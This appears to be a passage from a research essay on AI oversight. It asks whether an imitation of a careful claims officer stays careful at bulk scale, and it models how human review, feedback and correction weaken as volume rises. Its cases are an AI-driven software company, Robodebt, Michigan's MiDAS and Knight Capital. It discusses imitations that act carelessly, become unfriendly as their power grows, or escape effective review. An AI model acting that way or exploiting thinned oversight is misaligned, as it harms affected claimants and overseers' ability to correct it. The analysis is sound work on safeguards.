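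This works only while the imitator treats the careful policy as a serious candidate. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how unlikely a candidate can be before the imitator ignores it, so if the careful policy starts a million to one behind, $\alpha$ must be below about one in a million. The travel agency's $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$, well below that. At 0.005, the value in the earlier insurance calculation, the imitator would ignore the careful policy, find no disagreement and pay as usual.

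### Does the imitation know that it is in a bulk run?

Even if the training has captured the officer's whole policy, the imitation still needs the facts about its role as an input. If the engineers send it only the file, a faithful imitation will pay 95 times in 100, because the officer would be just as careless if she had the same file and no other news. She would be harder to keep uninformed, though, because she reads about the flood in the newspaper and hears colleagues talk about the backlog, while the imitation receives only what somebody has chosen to send.

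Methods that detect unfamiliar situations may not catch this, because the flood claim itself is ordinary. Only what the company will do with the answer is unusual, and a detector can't find that in the file. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes several such methods, which save the expert's time by requesting help in only some situations. In one of them, SafeDAgger, a separate classifier decides whether the learner may act or the expert takes over. Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, divides a research agenda on AI safety into detection and cautious behaviour, and notes that researchers have studied detection much less in systems that act than in image classification.

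The insurer could instead give the imitation a general warning that 1 answer in 1,000 will apply to 50,000 claims, without saying which. An answer would then affect about 51 claims on average, and the extra hour of checking would be worth about $255 per file. A conscientious officer given that warning would slow down on every file, and so would her copy. To avoid this slowdown, the insurer has to tell the imitation exactly which runs are bulk runs. The imitation would then hold most of those runs, which gives a manager with a backlog a reason to leave out the sentence identifying them.

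### Care that takes the form of waiting or asking

Some of the extra care a person takes is thinking, and a system that copies her outputs may reproduce the results of that thinking. Much of the rest is action. The officer might leave the file overnight, phone a few of the claimants, ask a colleague who handled the last flood, or say no to her manager.

If the insurer's software accepts only "pay" and "ask for documents", the copy cannot hold the batch, which the officer would do 85% of the time. A common way to handle a forbidden output is to remove it and scale up the others in proportion. Paying then rises from 10% to 67%, and asking for documents from 5% to 33%. The copy therefore pays all 50,000 claims in two runs out of three, even though there was no error in its training.

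A "hold" option fixes the arithmetic if somebody handles the cases the imitation holds. Giving the imitation the benefit of waiting is harder. A person benefits from waiting overnight because she sleeps, thinks and hears new things. A frozen system given the same input the next morning has the same output distribution, so waiting helps only if new information arrives in the meantime.

### People outside familiar conditions

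The reply also assumes that a person would behave at least as well in the new role as in the old one. Several people in forum discussions of imitation doubted this. Shminux commented under *Just Imitate Humans?* that people are reasonably benign while they have little power compared with others, and that they quickly stop being aligned with other people in unusual cases. Shminux guessed that Cohen meant to copy humans where they are mostly harmless and then extrapolate by adding computing power.

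The computer engineer Wei Dai developed a broader version of this worry in two posts from December 2018, listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. Wei Dai's term was "human safety problems", which Issawiki's *Human safety problem* explains as the human counterpart to a known failure of AI systems. Just as a cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office, a person may behave badly in a situation their experience hasn't prepared them for. Wei Dai suggested that AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, and their values would then give essentially random answers. Wei Dai once saw human failures as rare edge cases, like software bugs, but came to think that people probably "only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs.

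A person can know that the stakes are high and still not know which option is the careful one. In one of Wei Dai's examples, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Wei Dai asks whether it is all right to switch the game off, and whether it matters if the player saves it first but never means to resume it. Refusing to switch it off is no safe default, Wei Dai argued, because if the creatures don't matter, running the game for ever wastes resources that could do more good elsewhere. Flood claims present the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Holding the batch protects the insurer from 50,000 bad payments but leaves families with valid claims in flood-damaged houses.

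A forum comment quoted by Issawiki suggests that human friendliness is largely a tool for cooperating with people of similar power, and that it often breaks down in someone who gains a lot of power. A faithful imitation of a friendly person would then become unfriendly as its power grew, even if the copying were flawless. Neither this comment nor shminux's cites any data. The worry also seems weaker for the claims officer than for an imitation that polices the world. She already has far more power over each claimant than the claimant has over her, and her employer can still overrule her in a bulk run.

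Yudkowsky remarked that complicated enough work would break even a faithfully simulated Bob, a point that does not depend on power. Harris, who had proposed the thought experiment, agreed that this would happen in the limiting case, but Yudkowsky did not estimate where the limit lies.

If Yudkowsky is right, fidelity weakens the reply, because a perfect copy of Bob's policy includes his breakdown. There may also be no fact about what the officer would do in the imitation's position. An imitation that remembers its own work could make 25,000 decisions between breakfast and lunch. No officer has done that or could, so no record shows what she would do next. The insurer can avoid this problem by resetting the imitation after each file, so that it judges every claim as the officer would at nine o'clock. But a reset imitation can't notice that it has been refusing the same kind of claim all morning.

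### Reasons to expect caution to carry over

In the discussion under one of Wei Dai's posts, another researcher thought that the comparison between people and fragile AI systems was weaker than it looked. People's quick judgments may well go wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, the researcher argued, but people often know what they don't know, and they can also reason explicitly, which has worked well far from the conditions in which humans evolved. Wei Dai agreed that people can check intuition and reasoning against each other, and that they feel confused when the two conflict, but added that both can err in the same direction and that it isn't clear what a confused person should do. The claims officer is in an easier position than the player with the sentient creatures, because she can pass the problem on if she notices that she is unsure.

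There is some evidence that AI systems carry trained behaviour into new settings. The forum essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* notes that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. It suggests that early human-level systems might therefore keep following instructions even with much broader powers than they had in training, and that developers could then run them at very high speed and volume.

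This evidence may support the wrong policy. Models that follow instructions in a new language are repeating their old behaviour in a new setting, as the habitual policy does in a bulk run. The reply works only if the imitation changes its behaviour when its role changes, as the officer would, so it has to learn her reasons as well as her usual answers.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* gives some grounds for hope. AI systems will plausibly acquire concepts such as harmlessness and honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the systems aim at, although a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. A language model has also read a great deal about people who double-check when much is at stake, so the careful policy probably doesn't start with million-to-one odds against it. But that reading is about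 people in general, so the imitation may show an average person's caution instead of this officer's, especially since the model that Ahn and colleagues tested picked up so little of what sets individuals apart.

An insurer could test how much of this caution is real by giving officers files whose right answers it already knows. It would tell some officers that each answer settles one claim, and others that each answer settles 50,000. The difference in error rates would measure the extra care. A further group, with no chance to wait or consult anyone, would show how much of that care remains under the imitation's conditions. The insurer would then give the imitation the same notices and compare the change in its behaviour with the change in the officers' behaviour. Ordinary accuracy scores would not distinguish the habitual policy from the careful one. If 1 test file in 1,000 came from a bulk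 run, the two policies would give the same answers on the other 999.

The role could also grow in steps. The insurer could double the batch size ten times, from 50 claims to 51,200, and compare the officer with her copy at each step. One forum proposal would similarly extend a simulated researcher's working time from 3 months to 6, then 12, and eventually decades, so that no single step takes the simulation far from what came before.

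Until somebody runs such tests, it seems reasonable to expect some extra care from a good imitation that knows its role and has a way to stop, but not a tenfold reduction in errors. Even if the one-sentence notice about 50,000 claims halved the error rate, which would be a large effect, the unreviewed imitation would still let through five times as many errors per decision as the officer with her supervisor.

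## What is lost when other people's review is removed?

A supervisor who stops 90% of the claims officer's wrong decisions cuts the harm tenfold, but only while the supervisor reads every file. Reading takes time, so if the insurer makes more decisions than its supervisors can read, the protection shrinks even if nobody decided to remove it.

Let $e$ be the share of decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share that a reviewer checks before they take effect, and $d$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches in the files they check. The share of all decisions that are wrong and still take effect is

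$$e(1 - cd)$$

If $N$ files arrive each day and the reviewer can check only $K$ of them, then $c = K/N$. The reviewer catches a share $dK/N$ of all the errors, which falls towards zero as $N$ grows.

Suppose the supervisor can check 50 files a day and catches 90% of the errors in them. When 500 files arrive, the supervisor reads one in ten and catches 90% of the errors in that tenth, which is 9% of all the errors. With the officer's error rate of 1 in 100, the daily averages are:

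| Claims decided | Share checked | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 10% | 5 | 0.45 | 4.55 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.45 | 499.55 |

Ten times as many claims produce 91 times as many harmful errors, although the supervisor works as hard and as well as before. The insurer could hire more supervisors to keep up, but if each handles 50 files, it would need 1,000 of them for 50,000 claims, as many as the officers it had avoided hiring.

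The supervisor could also skim all 500 files, giving each a tenth of the usual time. A full reading misses 10% of errors. If every minute of reading has the same chance of exposing an error not yet found, a tenth of a reading misses $0.1^{0.1}$, or 79%, so skimming would catch 21%, which is better than 9%. But if an error shows only after the supervisor has compared the claim with the policy wording and the invoices, skimming may catch nothing. Sorting by risk looks more promising. If half of all errors fall in the riskiest tenth of files, fully checking that tenth catches 45% of them.

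In the table, files are assumed to take effect even if nobody has read them. If every payment needed a signature, the error rate among paid claims would stay at 1 in 1,000, but 450 claims a day would join a queue. An insurer that bought an imitation for its speed has a reason to drop the signature requirement.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

So far $d$ has stayed at 90% whoever made the decision, but it may be lower when the reviewer knows that a machine made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. In aviation and in monitoring tasks, people using older automated systems overlooked problems that the systems had failed to flag and acted on wrong advice from them. Researchers have since found the bias in decisions made with AI, including medical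 diagnosis. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

Suppose the supervisor catches 90% of errors in the officer's files but only 60% of the same errors in files marked as the imitation's (invented figures). Then 4 decisions in 1,000 do harm instead of 1, even if the supervisor reads every file. The outputs and the supervisor's workload are the same, and only the name on the file has changed. This difference in review breaks the fairness condition in Cohen and colleagues' proof, though the insurer may believe it has kept every safeguard.

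Some deference is reasonable, because if the imitation is wrong once in 100 cases, a supervisor who approves everything unread is right 99 times in 100. A supervisor who reads 50 files a day would see an error about every two days. With a better imitation, wrong once in 1,000 cases, the supervisor would read for about 20 working days between errors and get little practice at spotting them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The bias may also fade over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier habits.

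*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Awareness may raise $d$ a little, but it doesn't give reviewers more time. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer has nearly ten minutes for each of 50 files, but less than one minute for each of 500.

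### A company that doubled its output

The best recent evidence on how review weakens comes from software. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the product. If the change later proves bad, someone can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests opened by the average active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

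It is less certain how much of the rise AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. He and his colleagues compared each developer's monthly output with the same developer's earlier months and with coworkers' output that month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause.

| | Before the target | End of the study |
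|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore about doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. As in the insurance table, the amount of careful work stayed fixed while the volume grew. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large.

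For a while, the company let the queue grow instead. Before the rise, one in ten pull requests with a written comment took longer than about 63 hours from first draft to decision. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Total waiting times recovered only because more work skipped this queue. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

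Volume alone seems to have been enough to thin review, without reviewers deferring to the machine. After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision, and people were no less likely to review them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the label may also mark harder changes, but it gives no sign that reviewers scrutinized code less because an AI had written it.

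Human review coverage fell from 89% to 68%, yet reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end than at the beginning. If review had been stopping many bad changes, the cut should have let more of them into the product, and reverts should have risen. The result counts against the view that less review must lower quality.

By the formula, if human reviewers had been catching 90% of the changes that would otherwise be reverted, the cut in coverage would have nearly doubled the share slipping through, from 20% to 39%. Unless something had replaced those reviewers, a rise that large would be hard to miss. If they had been catching only 20%, the share would have risen from 82% to 86%, which is too small a change to see in a noisy monthly series. So human review may have been a weak filter for this kind of error, but the records are also consistent with the AI reviewers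 having taken over the work, or with the AI-written changes having contained fewer such errors to begin with.

Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays the same, the number of reverts doubles when output doubles. The actual rise was smaller because the share fell. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, a developer's reverts had grown by a factor of 1.4 and their pull requests by a factor of 1.8. The number of bad changes matters to customers whose software breaks, although they also get more new features.

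The revert rate misses many problems, because a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The rate leaves out security holes that nobody has found, outages that engineers fixed with new code, and code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may also take longer to find, which would keep the revert rate low even if the code were no better.

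Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but without the company's bug records it is impossible to tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. One check suggests they were old. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same place, but also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same amount. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that harm could still emerge more slowly.

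Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to reverse, because a company can undo a bad change with another change. Withdrawing a false debt notice doesn't undo its effect on a family that has already read it.

### Robodebt

Two governments removed human review from decisions about people. The first was Australia's, which from 2015 to 2019 recovered alleged welfare overpayments through a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

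The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that people on benefits reported with the earnings that their employers reported to the tax office. Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (the official who investigates complaints about the federal government), described the older process in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk, and staff investigated roughly the top 20,000 because they didn't have time to investigate the rest. The department didn't demand money over discrepancies that nobody had looked at, so the limit on staff time also limited how many people it could wrongly accuse.

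The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, describes what staff did in those 20,000 cases. A compliance officer searched the person's file for relevant information and contacted them to see whether the discrepancy had a simple explanation. If it didn't, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

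The new process relied on *income averaging*, which divides a person's income evenly over the fortnights in a period, often a whole year. But by law, benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. A program that treats this average as her actual income will calculate that she failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits.

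Before Robodebt, officers used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average matched their real earnings. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default.

| | Before | Robodebt's online system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | about 20,000 | about 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Who gathered the evidence | A compliance officer, from the file, the person and the employer | The person accused |
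| When averaging applied | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Whenever the person gave no other information that the department accepted |
| What silence led to | Questions to the employer | A debt, and often a 10% penalty |

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its staff had once investigated in a year. It also stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers. People had to disprove debts that sometimes went back five years or more, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its first letters to push people online.

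The only check left was the recipient's reply, and the department had evidence from its 2015 pilots that most people wouldn't reply, since only about 40% had got in touch. Others logged in and correctly confirmed the annual figure, without any warning that the program would then average it. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with.

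One complaint that Glenn investigated shows how much a debt could change when a person checked it against the right papers. A woman who had studied and worked irregular hours in 2013 was told she owed A$4,386. One of her former employers had closed, and another had archived its records. She asked for a reassessment in early November 2016 and later sent payslips, but in December a debt collector demanded immediate payment in full. In January an official reassessed the case by hand and cut the debt to A$508. She wrote to the minister that by then she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts.

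In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) gives the scheme's net cost as A$565 million.

Reviewers higher up could have stopped the rule itself. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside individual debts because an average couldn't prove what anyone had earned. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2017 Glenn accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had, and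 ministers then cited this as proof that the scheme was sound.

A review of the rule can fail for reasons unrelated to automation. Some of these reviewers never had the facts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct.

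### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Robodebt replaced the rule and the staff at about the same time, which makes it hard to measure how much difference the staff had made. Figures from Michigan allow a better estimate. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment insurance agency used a program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to identify fraud and set penalties. The program made the finding alone in some cases, and in others it opened the case before an investigator took over.

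The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed both groups. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reported on 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| | Program alone | Program, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
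| Number reversed, approximately | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The error rate with investigators was about half the rate without them, but that comparison may understate how many unsound accusations they stopped. Every case in the table ended in a penalty, so the 44% error rate covers only the accusations that investigators let stand. The program alone produced 5.7 unsound findings for each sound one (85 to 15), and the program with an investigator produced 0.79 (44 to 56). If the two groups started with the same mix of cases, and the investigators never dropped a sound accusation, they must have stopped 86% of the unsound ones.

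That figure is close to the 90% assumed for the insurer's supervisor, but it holds only if the groups started alike, and the agency did not assign cases at random. The investigators deserve less of the credit if the agency sent them the cases with better evidence, and more if it sent them the confusing ones.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. The program had often correctly identified a problem with the payment but mislabeled it as fraud. Telling a mistake from a lie takes some inquiry, and the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) mentions that the cases with staff involvement had included contact with the claimant.

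Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of a major fault in importing data, which meant that the program often accused people without all the information it needed. An investigator can notice that a file is incomplete and call someone about it. Part of the gap between 85% and 44% may therefore come from missing data that a better-built program would have had. The 93% in the headline, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) also reported, came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

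In August 2015 the agency returned all fraud decisions to trained staff. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### A bad rule and a missing check

Michigan's investigators still let through thousands of unsound accusations, partly because of how the agency used wage records. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 reviewers had gone through 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake in Australia, but in these Michigan cases staff had been involved. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaged wages.

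About 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases reviewed, did not involve averaging. Reversals of averaging cases made up another 34% of the cases reviewed. Some of the people in those cases probably had committed fraud, because the reviewers reversed an averaging case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't.

A reviewer can catch a slip because the reviewer knows what the decision should have been. When the office's own rule is wrong, the reviewer applies the same rule and approves. The earlier formula can take account of this. Let $s$ be the share of decisions that are wrong through slips and $r$ the share that are wrong because of a rule that decider and reviewer both follow. The share that does harm is then

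$$s(1 - cd) + r$$

Review has no effect on the second term. Suppose 8 of the claims officer's errors in every 1,000 decisions are slips, and 2 come from a faulty paragraph in the company manual that her supervisor would not recognise as wrong. If the supervisor reads everything and catches 90% of slips, 2.8 decisions in 1,000 do harm. Without the supervisor, 10 do, so removing review multiplies the harm by about 3.6. The tenfold figure applies only if all of her errors are ones her supervisor would recognise.

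From July 2015, before Australia's online system opened, officers applied the same bad rule by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. When a person didn't respond to the letter, officers still treated the employer's annual figure as enough to raise a debt, so their involvement did little to help. People who did respond were better off because, as Glenn noted, they had all spoken to an officer who could listen to an explanation, make a judgment and enter the right figures.

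Glenn's comparison of the automated system with the old manual process leaves out everyone who stayed silent, for whom an officer would once have gone to the employer. Among people who made contact, about 20% turned out to have no debt, much the same as in the manual process, which seems to favour the automated system.

So the rule made the debts unsound, with or without a computer. Removing the staff also meant that nobody at the department was left to find out what people who didn't reply had really earned, and that staff time no longer limited the number of cases. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, the same rule would have taken about 19 years to reach 381,000 people, assuming one case each, and tribunals and journalists would have had most of that time to object. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's view that removing the human element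 was a key factor in the harm.

Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS imitated a person. Both applied short written rules to records, and a careful officer using her own judgment would not have applied those rules to every file. We therefore can't use the 85% to estimate how often a faithful imitation would be wrong. The two schemes also removed the officials who investigated the cases, whereas the insurer keeps a copy of its investigator and removes only the supervisor. The schemes are relevant to the insurer only because someone used to check proposed decisions before they took effect, that person had been stopping a good share of the errors, and the agency's savings depended on removing that check.

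A perfect imitation doesn't protect against the bad rule either. If the officer follows the faulty paragraph in the manual, her copy follows it too, in 100 of the 50,000 claims it decides each day. People who handle files sometimes notice such a paragraph because they keep seeing cases where it gives absurd results for families. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency consult its frontline staff when it designs new programs and give them better ways to report problems to managers, but this depends on having staff who still read the files.

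## What happens when decisions are carried out before their results are known?

A claims officer who works without a supervisor still has some protection against her own mistakes, because she hears about some of them. A claimant phones to object, and she handles the next file differently. A perfect imitation of her would respond to the same complaint in the same way. But if the insurer gives it 50,000 files in one run and collects the decisions at the end, no complaints arrive during the run, so it decides the last file with no more feedback than it had for the first.

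### One at a time and all at once

Let $x_t$ be file number $t$, $a_t$ the decision on it, and $o_t$ whatever comes back. As before, $h_{<t}$ contains everything that happened before file $t$, and $h_0$ is what the decider knew at the start. The probability of a whole series of decisions and results is a product with one pair of factors for each file:

$$P_{\text{one at a time}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid x_t, h_{<t})\,\mu(o_t \mid h_{<t}, x_t, a_t)$$

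$$P_{\text{batch}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid x_t, h_0)\,\mu(o_t \mid h_{<t}, x_t, a_t)$$

Both lines have the same policy $\pi$ and environment $\mu$. They differ only in that the officer's information grows with every file, while the batch run uses $h_0$ throughout. The batch run therefore violates the premise that an observation comes between each action and the next.

Suppose a new policy has an unclear clause. The officer wrongly refuses 1 in 5 of the claims that depend on it until somebody corrects her, and 1 in 100 afterwards. If each wrongly refused claimant objects before she opens the next file, the chance that she wrongly refuses the first three is $0.2 \times 0.01 \times 0.01$, or 2 in 100,000. If the imitation decides all three in a batch before anyone can object, the chance is $0.2^3$, or 8 in 1,000, which is 400 times as high. An auditor who showed the officer any file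 from the batch, with the information the imitation had, would find that she too would refuse it 1 time in 5, so checking files one at a time would not reveal this difference.

A batch run can match even the officer's long-run figures for each file and still produce combinations of decisions the officer never makes. Suppose one surveyor is free and two claimants need a visit. The officer sends the surveyor to the first claimant on half of such days and to the second on the other half. A batch run that decides each file separately at 50% reproduces both figures, but on a quarter of days it assigns the surveyor to both claimants, and on another quarter to neither.

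### Errors made before the first correction

If a decider makes $n$ decisions a day, a share $e$ of them are wrong, and $T$ days pass before somebody notices, the number of wrong decisions made before the first correction is

$$H = n\,e\,T$$

With a ten-day delay, the officer makes $50 \times 0.01 \times 10 = 5$ wrong decisions, while the imitation makes 5,000. To keep the imitation's total to 5, somebody would have to notice the errors within a hundredth of a working day, or just under five minutes.

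The rule matters most for errors the officer could stop making once she learned of them, such as misreading a clause. If her errors are unrelated slips, a complaint about one file doesn't stop her from making another in the next, and the delay only determines how long each claimant waits for a correction.

The rule also treats $T$ as the same for both, although the one that makes errors faster provokes a complaint sooner. Suppose only 1 wronged claimant in 10 complains, and the complaint takes ten days to arrive. On average the tenth error is the first to provoke a complaint, so before the first complaint arrives the officer makes $10 + 5 = 15$ errors and the imitation makes $10 + 5{,}000 = 5{,}010$, which is 334 times as many rather than 1,000 times.

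*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies learners in the same position, such as a website that must choose advertisements for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked. A learner's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. When results follow a stable random pattern, delay raises the upper bound on regret by an amount that grows with the largest number of decisions awaiting results at any one time. With a ten-day delay, that number is 500 for the officer and 500,000 for the imitation.

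When Joulani and colleagues don't assume a stable pattern, the delay multiplies their bound instead of adding to it. Their method for that case starts a new copy of the learner whenever all existing copies are waiting for results. At the imitation's pace, the method would need 500,001 copies, each learning from only a tiny part of the work.

When claims arrive steadily, the imitation need not make a larger share of its decisions without results than the officer does. Over a working year of 250 days, both make the first ten days' decisions, or 4% of the total, without results. The imitation's share is larger when the job has a fixed size. If a storm produces 50,000 claims, the officer needs four years to decide them and makes the first 1% without results, while the imitation finishes in a day and makes all of them without results. A thousand officers who cleared the backlog in a day would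 also decide every claim without results, and the single officer's slower method would leave some families waiting four years.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The value of $T$ depends partly on how quickly people can understand and stop a fast system. On 1 August 2012, staff at the American stockbroker Knight Capital needed about 45 minutes to do this when their system failed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

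Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, which still had a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old switch, and on the eighth server that switch turned the old function back on. The function had once stopped sending orders when the customer had enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the function.

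When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server, and it kept sending smaller orders for each of them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

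Between 8:01 and the 9:30 opening, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alarm and lagged in heavy trading. The router kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on the old function there too.

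Knight's losses are useful for comparing machine speed with human reaction time. The router averaged about 1,500 trades a second. A person entering the same unwanted orders by hand, one every ten seconds, would have placed 270 in 45 minutes, and would probably have noticed that the customers already had their shares. The losses aren't evidence of how often a faithful imitation errs, because the router didn't imitate anyone and its fault was old code that no trader would have followed.

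### How much damage fits into the delay

The rule estimates what Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls a system's *damage potential*, which is the damage a failing system could do before a human operator could correct it. It depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system acts, how long correction takes, how far the system can reach and how much ammunition it carries.

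Scharre, then at the think tank Center for a New American Security, compares three weapons that could use the same sensor and targeting program to attack radars. If the program mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the damage would depend on how the military had deployed it. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, and that person can decline to fire another. A Harpy, a munition that circles while it looks for a target, can search for more than two and a half hours but can destroy only one radar. A hypothetical autonomous drone could keep firing at friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

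Human control reduces the damage only if the person has time to use it. Scharre distinguishes a system that waits for approval after each task from one that keeps going unless a person stops it. He writes that giving an inattentive passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control".

People also need time to find out what has gone wrong. Scharre recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the first failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Five seconds may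 be enough to refuse an obviously wrong target, but probably not to work out why a system has chosen a plausible one.

A limit on money can work like the limit on ammunition. If the insurer's payment account held only enough money for 200 claims, a faulty run would stop after paying 200, even if nobody was watching. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares collected, but the limit wasn't linked to anything that could stop the router.

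The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, gives a broader account of why some organisations have time to correct mistakes and others don't. In a *tightly coupled* system, steps follow a fixed order, with no room for delay and few spare resources. In a *loosely coupled* one, people can wait, change the order or find a substitute. His example is a university, which can delay or retract a mistaken decision. He also classes welfare agencies as loosely coupled, though Robodebt fits that description badly.

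Perrow also observes that loosely coupled systems have buffers "fortuitously available", while tightly coupled systems have only the ones their designers put in. At the insurer, letters may wait overnight for the post, and the payments clerk may ask about a strange file on Monday. Nobody designed these pauses as safeguards, so they won't be on the company's list of safeguards to rebuild when it connects an imitation directly to its payments system.

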